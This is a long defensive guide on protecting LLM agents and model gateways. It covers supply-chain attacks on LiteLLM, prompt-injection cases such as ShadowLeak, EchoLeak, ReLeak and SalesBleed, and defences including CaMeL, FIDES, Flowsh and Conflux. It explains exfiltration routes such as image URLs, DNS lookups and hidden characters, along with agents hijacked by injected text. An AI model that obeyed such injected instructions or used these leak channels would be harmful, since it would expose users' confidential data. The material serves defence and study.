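4. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish more often, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens.
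5. The malicious version went out on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed within about 80 minutes, and the package was off PyPI after less than two hours.

In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected companies is probably much smaller. None had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. But within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could use. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware also ran whenever Python started, so it could steal credentials on a computer where nobody had yet used the gateway.

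| Precaution | Effect on the March attack | Effect on the October attack |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM revokes an exposed key at once | Little, unless it had learned of the theft before the upload | The attacker could not have taken the first step |
| LiteLLM uses publishing credentials that last minutes | The stolen token would probably have expired | None, because the attacker used the real release process |
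| LiteLLM limits its GitHub token to proposing changes in a few projects | None, because the attackers needed only the right to publish | The attacker could not have switched off the restriction, but might still have stolen secrets from those projects |
| Customers wait a day before installing new versions | They would have avoided it | They would have avoided it |

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces a stored publishing token with short-lived credentials. This blocked the method used in March but not the October attack, in which the attacker controlled the process authorized to receive those credentials. Revoking one key in May would have prevented the October attack.

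Waiting a day to install an update does little harm, but companies should make an exception for security fixes. Crosley describes a flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account on a company's LiteLLM gateway make the gateway send its provider keys to an address they chose. LiteLLM released the fix in August, and a company that was slow to install it left all those keys exposed.

A company can also limit what an intruder would find. The gateway should run on a machine that holds only provider keys, each with a spending limit, and that can connect only to the providers' addresses. The connection restriction would have stopped both the August flaw and the malware from sending keys to an unknown server, but it would not have protected a developer's laptop with the same package installed.

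### Signatures, secure hardware and a local gate

The simplest way to avoid a dishonest gateway is to connect directly to the provider, which suits a company that uses only one. Researchers have proposed several safeguards for companies that need a gateway.

Luo and colleagues propose sign-c, a system in which the provider signs its tool calls, much as mail systems sign emails to prove which domain sent them.

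1. The provider reduces the reply to the parts that determine what the application will do: the tool calls in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped.
2. It converts these into a standard form, so that a gateway can still change the spacing or the order of fields without invalidating the signature.
3. It then signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩

where *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request and *c* the tool calls, *κ* is the conversion to standard form, and *H* is a hash, or fingerprint. Including the session and turn stops a gateway from reusing an old reply, and including the request ties the tool calls to what the application actually asked.

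4. A small program next to the application recomputes *b* and checks the signature before any tool runs. It gets the provider's public key by a route that the gateway doesn't control, and it rejects replies with no signature.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered tool call and accepted every unaltered one. It added 0.0167% to the response time, or about 1.7 milliseconds on a ten-second reply. The signature doesn't cover ordinary text, so a gateway could still falsify a summary. It also doesn't protect against prompt injection, because the provider would still sign a tool call caused by an injected email.

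Signing responses adds little overhead, but only the provider can do it. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that did so in April 2026. Luo and colleagues write that providers attach nothing a customer could verify, and Crosley was still waiting for signed responses in October. Companies should plan without signed responses for now.

Secure hardware can protect text passing through a gateway without the provider's cooperation. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, put the part of the gateway that handles text into an *enclave*, a region of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware produces a signed statement of which code is running there, and the customer's software sends the request only if that code matches a version the customer has inspected. The gateway's operator can still choose accounts and bill for usage, but sees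 only details such as timing, message lengths and token counts.

Xie and colleagues' prototype, AEGIS, added about six milliseconds per request and blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had defined, including credential theft. It relies on the hardware being sound and doesn't cover attacks that infer secrets from the processor's physical behaviour. Customers also have to inspect the code, so the team kept it to 851 lines. When the team planted ten faults to see whether coding agents could do the inspection, one agent found all ten and another found eight. The code is short partly because it passes text through unchanged. A gateway that translates between providers' formats or screens messages for personal data would need a much larger program in the enclave, which would be harder to inspect.

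The third safeguard, which a company can install today, is a local gate that blocks every tool call its rules don't explicitly allow. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that allowed shell commands to download only from listed sites and install only listed packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, for instance by hosting the malicious file on a permitted site.

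That test covered shell commands, which are hard to restrict because a single command can do almost anything. The sales assistant has a handful of tools with narrow arguments, so a gate should work much better there. If the worker can email only the enquirer, an attacker who knows this still can't make it email anyone else.

| Safeguard | Forged tool calls | A gateway that reads the context | Prompt injection | Who has to act |
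|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed tool calls | Blocks them | Helps only if the provider also supports sign-c's optional encryption | No effect | Provider |
| Gateway in secure hardware | Blocks them | Blocks it | No effect | Gateway operator |
| Local gate | Blocks those outside its rules | No effect | Blocks calls outside its rules | Company |

Of the three, only the local gate limits injections, so a company should build it first. The gate doesn't keep the context secret, so the company still has to choose its gateway carefully and send it as little context as possible.

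### Tools that the provider runs

All of this assumes that the application runs the tools. Providers increasingly offer to run them instead. Anthropic and OpenAI can search the web, execute code and connect to outside MCP servers while the model is still working on its reply. This saves developers a lot of work, but the tool call no longer comes back to the application first, so the policy check can't block it. The traffic also starts in the provider's data centre, so the company's firewall can't inspect it.

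In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware demonstrated an attack they called ShadowLeak. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers material, writes reports and could be connected to a user's Gmail account. The attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim later asked the agent to research their inbox, the agent read the email, collected personal details from other messages and sent them to the attacker by opening a web address that contained them.

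EchoLeak sent the data out through the employee's browser, so a company could have spotted or blocked the request on its own network. ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's servers. The agent combined private mail, strangers' text and web access within the provider's systems, and a customer's only defence was not to connect the mailbox.

Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August, before Radware published its findings in September. According to Radware, the agent would then open web addresses only exactly as supplied. The researchers got around this with a set of complete addresses that together could spell out the data, and OpenAI closed that route in December. Customers didn't have to do anything to receive either fix, but they had no way to protect a connected mailbox in the meantime.

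Companies have some control over provider-run tools. OpenAI lets developers restrict web search to stored copies of pages, so that a search can't contact an attacker's server, but it warns that the preview versions of the tool ignore this setting and go online. Anthropic's shell and text-editing tools run on the customer's machines, so the policy check can apply to their calls. When a provider connects to an outside MCP server, the company can still supply a token with narrow rights, as it would for any other tool.

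In the sales assistant, neither the reader nor the worker should use live provider-run tools. The worker handles contracts, and its search queries could leak their contents. The reader has no private data to leak, but a live search or connector would let an injection fetch more instructions from the attacker.

Turning these tools off in each request may not be enough if the request passes through someone else's gateway. Four of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. The application can refuse to run a tool call it receives, but it can't undo a search the provider has already made. Where a provider allows it, the company should switch the tools off for its whole account.

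## How can an agent use untrusted text without being steered by it?

The split sales assistant is safe largely because it discards most of each enquiry, but many office tasks can't be done without the discarded text. A summary of a supplier's email has to include the supplier's points, and a reply has to go to whatever address the customer wrote down.

An agent can move untrusted text from place to place without showing it to the model that plans its actions. Alternatively, the model can read the text, provided that software records this and restricts what the agent may do afterwards. The more recent designs combine the two approaches.

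### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides the agent into two models and a controller, which is ordinary code. The privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to call. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools, stores the results and passes text to and from the quarantined model.

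Suppose the salesperson asks for a summary of the latest enquiry.

1. The privileged model asks for the latest enquiry. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name VAR1, and the model learns only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the enquiry's text and sends the request to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and reports that it is ready.
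4. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the summary appears on the salesperson's screen.

The privileged model has handled the whole task without reading anything the enquirer wrote. An injection can still take over the quarantined model and falsify the summary, but it can't make the agent call a tool. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's output directly only when the controller has confirmed that the output is a choice from a fixed list, such as the eight product lines in the split assistant.

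Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary needs as much care as the enquiry, because an injection in the enquiry can make the quarantined model copy it into the summary. The summary could also persuade the salesperson who reads it to paste customer data into a website.

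### Six patterns and what each gives up

The Dual LLM pattern is one of six that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe for developers in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern gives up some flexibility. Each aims to prevent untrusted text from triggering harmful actions once an agent has read it.

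| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to one of several ready-made actions and never sees the result | Requests that nobody foresaw, and answers that build on a result | Nothing through results, though a hostile request could pick the wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Tasks where the next step depends on what the text says | Change what the planned calls contain |
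| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and another step combines the answers | Work that depends on the documents' wording | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles text by name only | Simplicity, and plans that respond freely to the text | Falsify the text behind a name |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the quarantined model | Tasks that nobody could program without first seeing the data | Change the values that the program handles |
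| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Answers that depend on the original wording | Influence the query, or attack through the data it returns |

Context minimisation differs from the other patterns in that the attacker is the user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to extract a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, the application removes the customer's message from the model's context, and the model then writes its answer from the search results alone.

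Fixing the plan in advance protects less than it seems to when the tools are powerful. In one case study, an assistant that organises files commits in advance to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection in a file could still make it search for confidential documents and copy them to a public network drive. Map-reduce works better here because a separate, isolated model processes each file and may answer only with a category, so a malicious file can affect only how the assistant treats that file.

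Another case study, an email assistant, is similar to the sales assistant. A user asks it to reply to a message, using the user's recent mail to find the information the sender wants. The assistant always reads the message, searches the mailbox, writes a draft and sends it, so it loses little by fixing these steps in advance. But an injection in the message can still change what the assistant searches for and what the draft says. It can even make the assistant encode stolen information in characters that don't show on screen, which a careful reviewer would miss.

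The Dual LLM pattern has the same weakness. The quarantined model needs both the sender's message and the user's private mail to write the draft. It has no tools, but the agent will send its output to the attacker.

### CaMeL

In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a system designed to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledged the flaw in the earlier pattern and described the researchers' example of it. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

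CaMeL's privileged model turns such a request into a program before any tool runs. For the sales assistant, where Bob is a customer who wants a price list, it might look like this:

```
notes    = latest_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=email)
document = fetch_from_drive(name)
send_email(to=address, attach=document)
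```

Under the Dual LLM pattern, anyone able to edit the notes could replace Bob's address with their own. The agent would then call the right tools in the right order but send the price list to the attacker.

CaMeL prevents this by tracking every value. A custom interpreter runs the program line by line, in a reduced version of Python without open-ended loops. It calls the tools and treats the quarantined model as another function. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains that each value has a record of its *sources* (where it came from) and its *readers* (who may see it). When the program computes one value from another, the interpreter carries the record over to the new value.

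Suppose a partner firm attended the meeting and can edit the notes. The drive's sharing list gives the salesperson and Bob read access to the price list.

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | The notes file, which the partner firm can edit | Salesperson, Bob, partner firm |
| name | The notes file, through the quarantined model | Salesperson, Bob, partner firm |
| address | The notes file, through the quarantined model | Salesperson, Bob, partner firm |
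| document | The drive, and the notes file, which supplied the name | Salesperson, Bob |

Before the last line runs, the interpreter hands the call, its arguments and their records to a policy check. In CaMeL this is a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Suppose the company's rule is that an attachment may go only to one of its readers unless the salesperson approves.

| Change to the notes | What the program would send | Outcome |
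|---|---|---|
| None | The price list to Bob | The email goes out |
| An attacker replaces Bob's address | The price list to the attacker | The salesperson has to approve it |
| An attacker replaces the document's name with that of an internal margin report | The margin report to Bob | The salesperson has to approve it |
| An attacker replaces the document's name with that of last year's price list, which Bob may also read | Last year's price list to Bob | The email goes out |

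The program is the same in every row because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the notes. The check catches both leaks but misses the wrong price list, because in that case nobody receives anything they weren't entitled to see. The company could add a rule that the document's name must come from a trusted source, but then the salesperson would have to approve every request of this kind.

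CaMeL also reduces what the model provider learns. The privileged model needs to be good at planning, so a company will probably rent it, but that model receives only the user's request. The quarantined model's task is easier, and Willison points out that a smaller model running on the company's own machines could do it, which would keep the notes inside the company.

CaMeL is a poor fit for a request such as "do what the customer asks in this email", because the model can't write the program until it knows what the customer wants. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, which Google DeepMind's researchers list among its limitations. *MetaPI* (2026) describes a configuration in which the default policy allowed every tool call. The fixed program still prevented an injection from adding steps, but nothing would have stopped the price list from going to the attacker's address.

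### FIDES and the rule for combining labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES uses similar records but keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time and can respond to what it learns. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which indicates whether an outsider could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which indicates who may read it.

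The simplest labels are trusted or untrusted, and public or secret. The more informative versions are lists of people. If *W*(*x*) is the set of people who could have written *x*, and *R*(*x*) the set who may read it, then anything made from both *x* and *y* has the labels

*W*(*xy*) = *W*(*x*) ∪ *W*(*y*)

*R*(*xy*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

A label becomes stricter when more parties could have written the data or fewer are allowed to read it. A model's output depends on everything in its context, and nobody can trace exactly how, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of the whole context.

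Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with that tool's policy. Two policies do most of the work:

- **Integrity.** A call that has consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it or its arguments.
- **Confidentiality.** A call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

An example from Microsoft shows how the second policy works. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, a curious colleague who isn't supposed to see those figures yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first message, and only Alex and Marco the second. Once the agent has read both, any reply it writes has the readers

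{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in that set, so the agent can't send him the reply unless Alex reviews it. If Priya had copied Marco in on the original message, the calculation would be

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

and the reply could go out on its own. Nobody attacked anything here. The check prevents an honest mistake in the same way that it would stop a theft.

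It also blocks a reply to Marco that uses nothing from Priya's message, because the label covers both messages the agent has read. If the agent answered Marco in a fresh context containing only his message, the label's readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

A company can combine the policies so that sending needs to satisfy only one of them. The agent may then send data to an unauthorised reader if nothing untrusted has influenced it, on the assumption that the user intended the disclosure. This lets a salesperson tell the assistant to send a confidential offer to a new customer. It would be wrong for Alex, because a system that treats all colleagues' email as trusted would send Marco the figures.

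### Hiding text only when necessary

Labels alone would make an agent nearly useless for email. Once the agent has read one message from a stranger, its context stays untrusted for the rest of the task. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies this one-way process, which it calls label creep. FIDES therefore borrows the use of variable names from the Dual LLM pattern. If a result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

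An agent can hide untrusted text from its model field by field. In a list of bank payments, the model can see the amounts and dates because the bank's system produced them, but it sees a variable in place of each description because the sender wrote it. This would have helped the digital bank in Vissers and Van hamme's test, where the injection reached the bank's assistant through a payment description.

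The model can learn about a value hidden in a variable in two ways. It can open the variable, which adds the text to the context and makes the context's label stricter. Or it can send the variable to a quarantined model along with a question and a required answer format. FIDES adds that format to the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list but reject free text.

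Costa and colleagues trace a request to check the latest three emails for a meeting invitation and add any meeting to the calendar.

1. The model calls the mail tool, and FIDES stores the emails as a variable.
2. The model has the quarantined model answer whether they contain an invitation, with yes or no as the only permitted answers.
3. It opens the answer, so one bit of untrusted information enters the context.
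4. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into a second variable.
5. It calls the calendar tool with that variable, without seeing what is in it.

CaMeL can also handle this task by writing a program that branches. FIDES works better when there are too many possible next steps to write out beforehand. In either system, a stranger can put a false meeting in the calendar because the agent accepts invitations by email.

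| | Dual LLM | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent decides on its steps | One at a time | All at once, before any tool runs | One at a time |
| What the planning model sees | The request, names and checked choices | The request, and error messages without the untrusted text | The request, trusted results, names, and anything it opens |
| What the software checks at a tool call | Nothing about the data's origin | The sources and readers of each argument | The labels of the call and of each argument |

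In the sales assistant example, the labels let only sales staff read the contracts, while staff and the enquirer may read the enquiry. Only staff may read a reply based on both documents, so it can't go to the enquirer without review, even if it reveals only a price that the salesperson would happily quote. The company could use the answer formats to get around this, by having a quarantined model read the contracts and choose one of eight price bands for the assistant to quote. Each reply would then reveal at most 3 bits about other customers' terms.

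That is a deliberate exception to the confidentiality rule. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object that when FIDES lets a small value through, nobody can tell from that run whether it was the harmless release the designer intended or a real leak. Someone in the company therefore has to decide whether releasing the price bands is acceptable, as the designer of the split assistant did for the eight product lines.

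### Microsoft's issue-triage agent

Microsoft has built FIDES into its Agent Framework, a kit for developing agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) demonstrates FIDES in an agent with four tools that sorts bug reports on GitHub.

| Tool | Label on what it returns | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue | Untrusted, and public if the repository is public | None |
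| Read a file | Trusted and private | None |
| Write a file | None needed | The context contains nothing untrusted |
| Post a comment | None needed | The context contains nothing private |

A stranger files a public issue that looks like an ordinary bug report but also asks for the contents of a file where the project keeps its passwords. When the agent reads the issue, its context becomes untrusted. In the demonstration, the model follows the request and reads the file. That call goes through, but it makes the context private as well as untrusted. When the agent then tries to post the passwords as a comment, the policy check blocks the call, though the developer can configure the check to let a person approve the comment.

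In the code and the step-by-step account, the private file triggers this block, although the introduction to the demonstration attributes it to the untrusted issue. The difference matters to anyone copying the design, because a rule against posting after reading untrusted text would stop the agent from answering any issue. The demonstration's rule lets the agent answer if it has read nothing private, so a stranger could still make it post a misleading comment. Changing files has the stricter condition, so if the issue had asked the agent to alter the project's build settings, the check would have blocked the change because the context was untrusted.

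All this assumes that the main model reads the issue in full. By default, though, the framework hides untrusted results and shows the main model only a variable name. A second model, which has no tools and can be smaller and cheaper, reads and summarises the issue. The main model never sees the request for the passwords, so it has no reason to open the file. The policy check still applies in case an injected instruction gets through.

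The main model also uses fewer tokens on long reports, but the agent needs an additional model call and works from summaries, which may leave out the one line of an error message that identifies the bug. Microsoft considers it reasonable to turn hiding off where the policy check is enough, which also makes the agent easier to debug. There is more reason to keep hiding on for the sales assistant, because strangers write to it all day and it has contracts to protect.

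The feature is part of the framework's core Python package from version 1.3.0, and Microsoft released it as experimental. Developers must label each source themselves, and the framework treats a tool without labels as trusted and public. The quarantined model can answer only one question at a time, with no follow-up.

### Labels in GitHub's own tools

The triage agent's developer had to write the labels by hand. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to have the MCP server supply them, so that any connected agent can use them. The server labels everything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and everything from a private one as private and trusted. These labels are crude, because a customer's bug report is labelled trusted if an employee pastes it into a private repository.

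The labels are off by default, and a company can turn them on in the server's configuration. The server sends them in a field that MCP reserves for additional information, so an agent that doesn't support them can ignore them. MCP has no agreed format for labels yet, though Microsoft intends to work with the MCP community on a proposal.

Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, has experimental support for these labels behind a feature flag. It keeps one label for the whole context and updates it after every tool result. It also applies built-in policies, which according to Microsoft so far cover only some of the GitHub MCP server's tools and no other MCP servers. A company could use it today to guard against the kind of leak between repositories that researchers demonstrated in 2025, but couldn't run the sales assistant on it.

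Microsoft has released an open-source MCP gateway that adds labels to results from servers that don't supply them. For each tool, the developer has to provide a description of the result format, a short function that works out the labels, and a policy. Microsoft provides a sample policy for posting in a Teams chat channel.

1. If nothing untrusted is in the context, the message goes out.
2. Otherwise, the policy looks up the channel's current members and compares them with the message's permitted readers.
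3. If every member may read the message, it goes out.
4. If not, the user has to approve it, and the request names the people who would gain access.

The same policy could apply to the channel the sales assistant shares with the partner firm. The lookup would catch changes that a fixed list would miss, such as the partner adding a subcontractor to the channel that morning. The salesperson would also get a more useful question than whether to allow a message.

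### Checking whole plans and several agents

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so a program may reach its last line before CaMeL detects that it breaks a rule. CaMeLoT adds a check before the program starts. It maps every path that execution could take, marks which values come from untrusted sources, and uses a model checker to search the whole map for a path that breaks a rule.

Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends him a message. If the rules allow messages only to recipients from trusted sources, CaMeLoT rejects the program before the program reads the channel. It then tells the planning model which path broke the rule, so the model can revise the program. For instance, if a security team's agent plans to disconnect a computer without approval, the planning model can add the approval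 step. This feedback can't carry an injection from the task's data, because no tool has run yet.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually close" or, at a sales company, "a manager must approve any discounted quote before it goes out". Because the map doesn't record how often a loop repeats, CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

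Untrusted text can also lose its label when several agents work together. One CaMeL agent can take a value from a tool result and include it in its instructions to another, which treats those instructions as a trusted request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes multi-CaMeL, which divides every message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool result out of the instructions, and values in the data part keep their labels. A separation like this could have helped in the multi-agent system that Chang and colleagues attacked, where they suspected that one agent had acted on another's request without seeing the email behind it.

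*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two other designs that extend the use of labels. SPIDES labels individual elements of a web page and checks what a browser agent types and clicks. GAAP keeps a record of what an agent has disclosed in earlier tasks.

Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking catches every flow of data, and that the proof for FIDES covers only one fixed form of agent loop. They designed a small programming language in which every value has a label and every operation passes that label on. Any exception has to appear in the program as an explicit instruction that an auditor can find. They proved the language's guarantee for all programs written in it, including those a model writes while the agent is running, and checked the proof with Lean. Developers would have to write their agents in the new language to benefit.

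### Flowsh

Many agents can run commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. For example, a sales assistant might use a shell to extract a table from a customer's PDF. FIDES can check an email before it is sent because the tool call contains the recipient and the text. But a shell command may start other programs that open files and contact servers, and nobody can reliably predict from the command what it will do.

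The usual solution is to ask the user for approval. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of these requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Flowsh monitors what a command does and asks the user only when its effects break a policy.

1. Each command runs in a sandbox. It starts with the label of the agent's context.
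2. Whenever the command opens a file or contacts a server, Flowsh adds the label of that source to the command's own.
3. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh checks them against its final label and either applies them or asks the user to approve them all together.
4. Network requests can't wait in the same way, because a request can't be taken back once a server has received it. A proxy checks each one before it leaves and blocks those that break a policy. The agent can ask for approval and run the command again.

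In one example, a user asks an agent to find published research and compare it with a confidential project. One of the papers contains an injected instruction to install a program that would send the project's design document to an attacker. The agent can download the paper and read the design document without approval, but it needs approval to install the program because it has read untrusted text and is trying to change protected files. A fixed sandbox would have either allowed everything or blocked the download too.

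Flowsh also stores labels with files, which addresses the weakness in Meta's Rule of Two that lets an injection pass between sessions through saved notes. With Flowsh, the notes would still be labeled untrusted weeks later, and any session that opened them would inherit the label. However, the label covers a whole file, so pasting in one untrusted sentence makes all the notes untrusted. Flowsh also counts a file as read whenever a command opens it, even if the contents have no effect.

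### Conflux

Conflux, also from November, replaces the trusted and untrusted labels with a list of everyone whose text has influenced the agent. The agent can take an action only if everyone on the list has permission to take it. Conflux takes these permissions from the company's existing access-control system, so the company doesn't need to write the separate label policies that CaMeL and FIDES require. If the author of any input is unknown, Conflux blocks the action.

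The list of authors has to carry over when text is copied. If a colleague copies a stranger's text into a new document and the system records only the colleague as its author, the permission check passes without considering the stranger. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore require every document to keep its sources' authors on the list. Conflux also repeats the check immediately before the action, in case somebody's access has changed since the first one.

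In their design, the order in which an agent works affects what it may do, because each new author whose text it reads can shrink the set of permitted actions but never expand it. An agent should therefore act before it reads more than it needs to. Suppose the salesperson asks the assistant to record a phone call in a customer's account and then summarise a new enquiry. If the assistant reads the enquiry first, the enquirer is added to the list of authors and the account update fails, since enquirers may not edit accounts. If it updates the account first, or reads the enquiry in a separate context, it can do both.

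Reordering the steps doesn't help when the update needs a value from the enquiry, such as a new delivery address. The natural solution is for the salesperson to grant permission for that one change. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have specified a single-use permission with an expiry date, but the running version of Conflux doesn't support it yet, so the salesperson would have to type in the address.

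## How does data get out, and can the exits be closed?

Conflux and the label systems need a reliable record of who wrote each piece of text. A company without one can still prevent leaks by closing exits, so that even if an injection can read every contract, it can't send anything out. The injection can still do damage inside the company. Zenity's *Zero Click Attacks When TTPs Resurface Across Platforms* describes an attack from August 2025 in which text planted through a web form could make Salesforce's Einstein assistant corrupt customer records.

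Exits are often the easiest thing to remove without making an assistant less useful. The sales assistant has to read enquiries and look up accounts to do its job, but it doesn't need to show images from outside websites, and few salespeople would mind if links to unknown sites appeared as plain text. Those two changes close one of its three exits. If the assistant also posts only in internal chat channels, the number of leak paths falls from 18 to 6, all of which end in an email.

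### Five kinds of exit

| Exit | How the data leaves | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Links and images on the user's screen | The browser requests an address that contains the data | Plain-text answers and no outside images |
| Domain-name lookups | The name that a program looks up contains the data | A check on the name before the lookup |
| Web requests by tools | A search, a page fetch or a program contacts a server | Stored copies of pages, and no network access for code |
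| Messages and shared records | An email, chat post or calendar invitation reaches an outsider | Recipients taken from trusted records |
| Writes to places outsiders can read | The agent saves data in a public project or a shared folder | A credential that can't write there |

An image is more dangerous than a link because the browser loads it without a click, as happened in EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

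Links can also leak data without a click in a chat service that builds previews, because the service fetches the linked page as soon as the message appears. If the service's own servers make the request, it doesn't pass through the company's firewall.

Data can also leave through domain-name lookups, which are easier to overlook. Before a program can contact a website, it has to turn the site's name into a network address. It sends the name to a resolver, usually run by the company or its internet provider, which queries the server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner can run that server and log every name it receives. If an injection puts a customer's name and a deal size in front of the attacker's domain name, the attacker has both as soon as the lookup arrives, even if a firewall then blocks the connection to the website. A full domain name can have at most 253 characters. At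 200 characters of data per lookup, sending a 20,000-character contract would take about 100 lookups.

A tool that may only read web pages can still leak data in the addresses it requests, as ShadowLeak did.

An attacker doesn't need a server to receive stolen data if an AI agent can write it to a public place. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that internal images from more than 300 organisations ended up in public GitHub projects during AI-assisted code reviews. These leaks look accidental, but an attacker could use prompt injection to cause them deliberately.

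### Closing them

There are two ways to deal with links and images in an answer. *Link redaction* searches the finished answer and removes any address that isn't on a list of allowed domains. It fails whenever the browser treats something as a link that the filter missed. The alternative is to show the model's answer as plain text and have ordinary code add the links the salesperson needs, such as by turning a contract number into a link to that contract. No address the model writes then becomes a working link, so this method doesn't depend on a filter to detect them.

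A *content security policy* is a useful second check. A web page gives the browser a list of allowed domains, and the browser refuses to load images from any others. The browser applies the list to the addresses it is about to load, so the check can't miss an address that the browser treats as a link. But the policy protects only that page, so it has no effect if the same answer appears in a chat service or a mail program.

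A list of allowed destinations should contain full host names. An entry that covers every address under a cloud company's domain also covers the pages of all its customers, and an attacker can become a customer in minutes.

Ideally, code that an agent writes and runs should have no network access. If the code needs software packages, the company can keep approved copies inside the sandbox. If it needs a few outside sites, all its traffic should go through a proxy that checks each domain name before looking it up, and the sandbox should have no other way to make lookups. Firewall rules often allow lookups because almost every program needs them. The company can test whether lookups get out by running a harmless program from the sandbox that looks up a name under a domain the company owns, then checking whether the lookup reached that domain's server.

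The test is worth doing even when the vendor's documentation promises isolation. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) describes three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot by the research team of the security company Cato Networks. Each began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the exits as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code, and reports that the sandbox's documented block on outbound traffic failed. Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real-world attacks.

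Email is the hardest exit to close because the sales assistant has to reply to strangers. The application can at least choose the recipient itself, from a record that outsiders can't edit. For an existing customer, that means an address an employee has confirmed, never one the model found in a message. An injection on a web page then can't make the assistant send a contract to a third party.

A new enquirer has no confirmed address, only the one on the form. If the assistant handles everything in one context, an enquirer can plant an instruction to include other customers' prices in the reply, and the reply will pass the recipient check because the attacker is the intended recipient. The remaining email paths therefore need the split, the confidentiality labels, or a salesperson who reads the draft carefully.

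### SalesBleed

Agentforce lets companies run agents on the customer records they keep in Salesforce. On 24 September 2026, Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, published an attack on Agentforce called SalesBleed. Like the undivided sales assistant, the target had a public enquiry form, a store of customer accounts and an agent that employees ask for help.

1. The attacker fills in a Web-to-Lead form, a standard Salesforce feature that turns a submission on a public website into a record of a *lead*, or potential customer. This requires no login.
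2. The record waits until an employee asks Agentforce to process it. The agent reads the planted text and treats it as part of the task.
3. The agent looks up other records. In Zenity's test it could open the table of accounts as well as the table of leads.
4. It puts what it found into the address of an image and includes the image in its answer.
5. Salesforce's link redaction, called Trusted URLs, should remove images from domains that the company hasn't approved. It misses this one, and the data leaves without a click.

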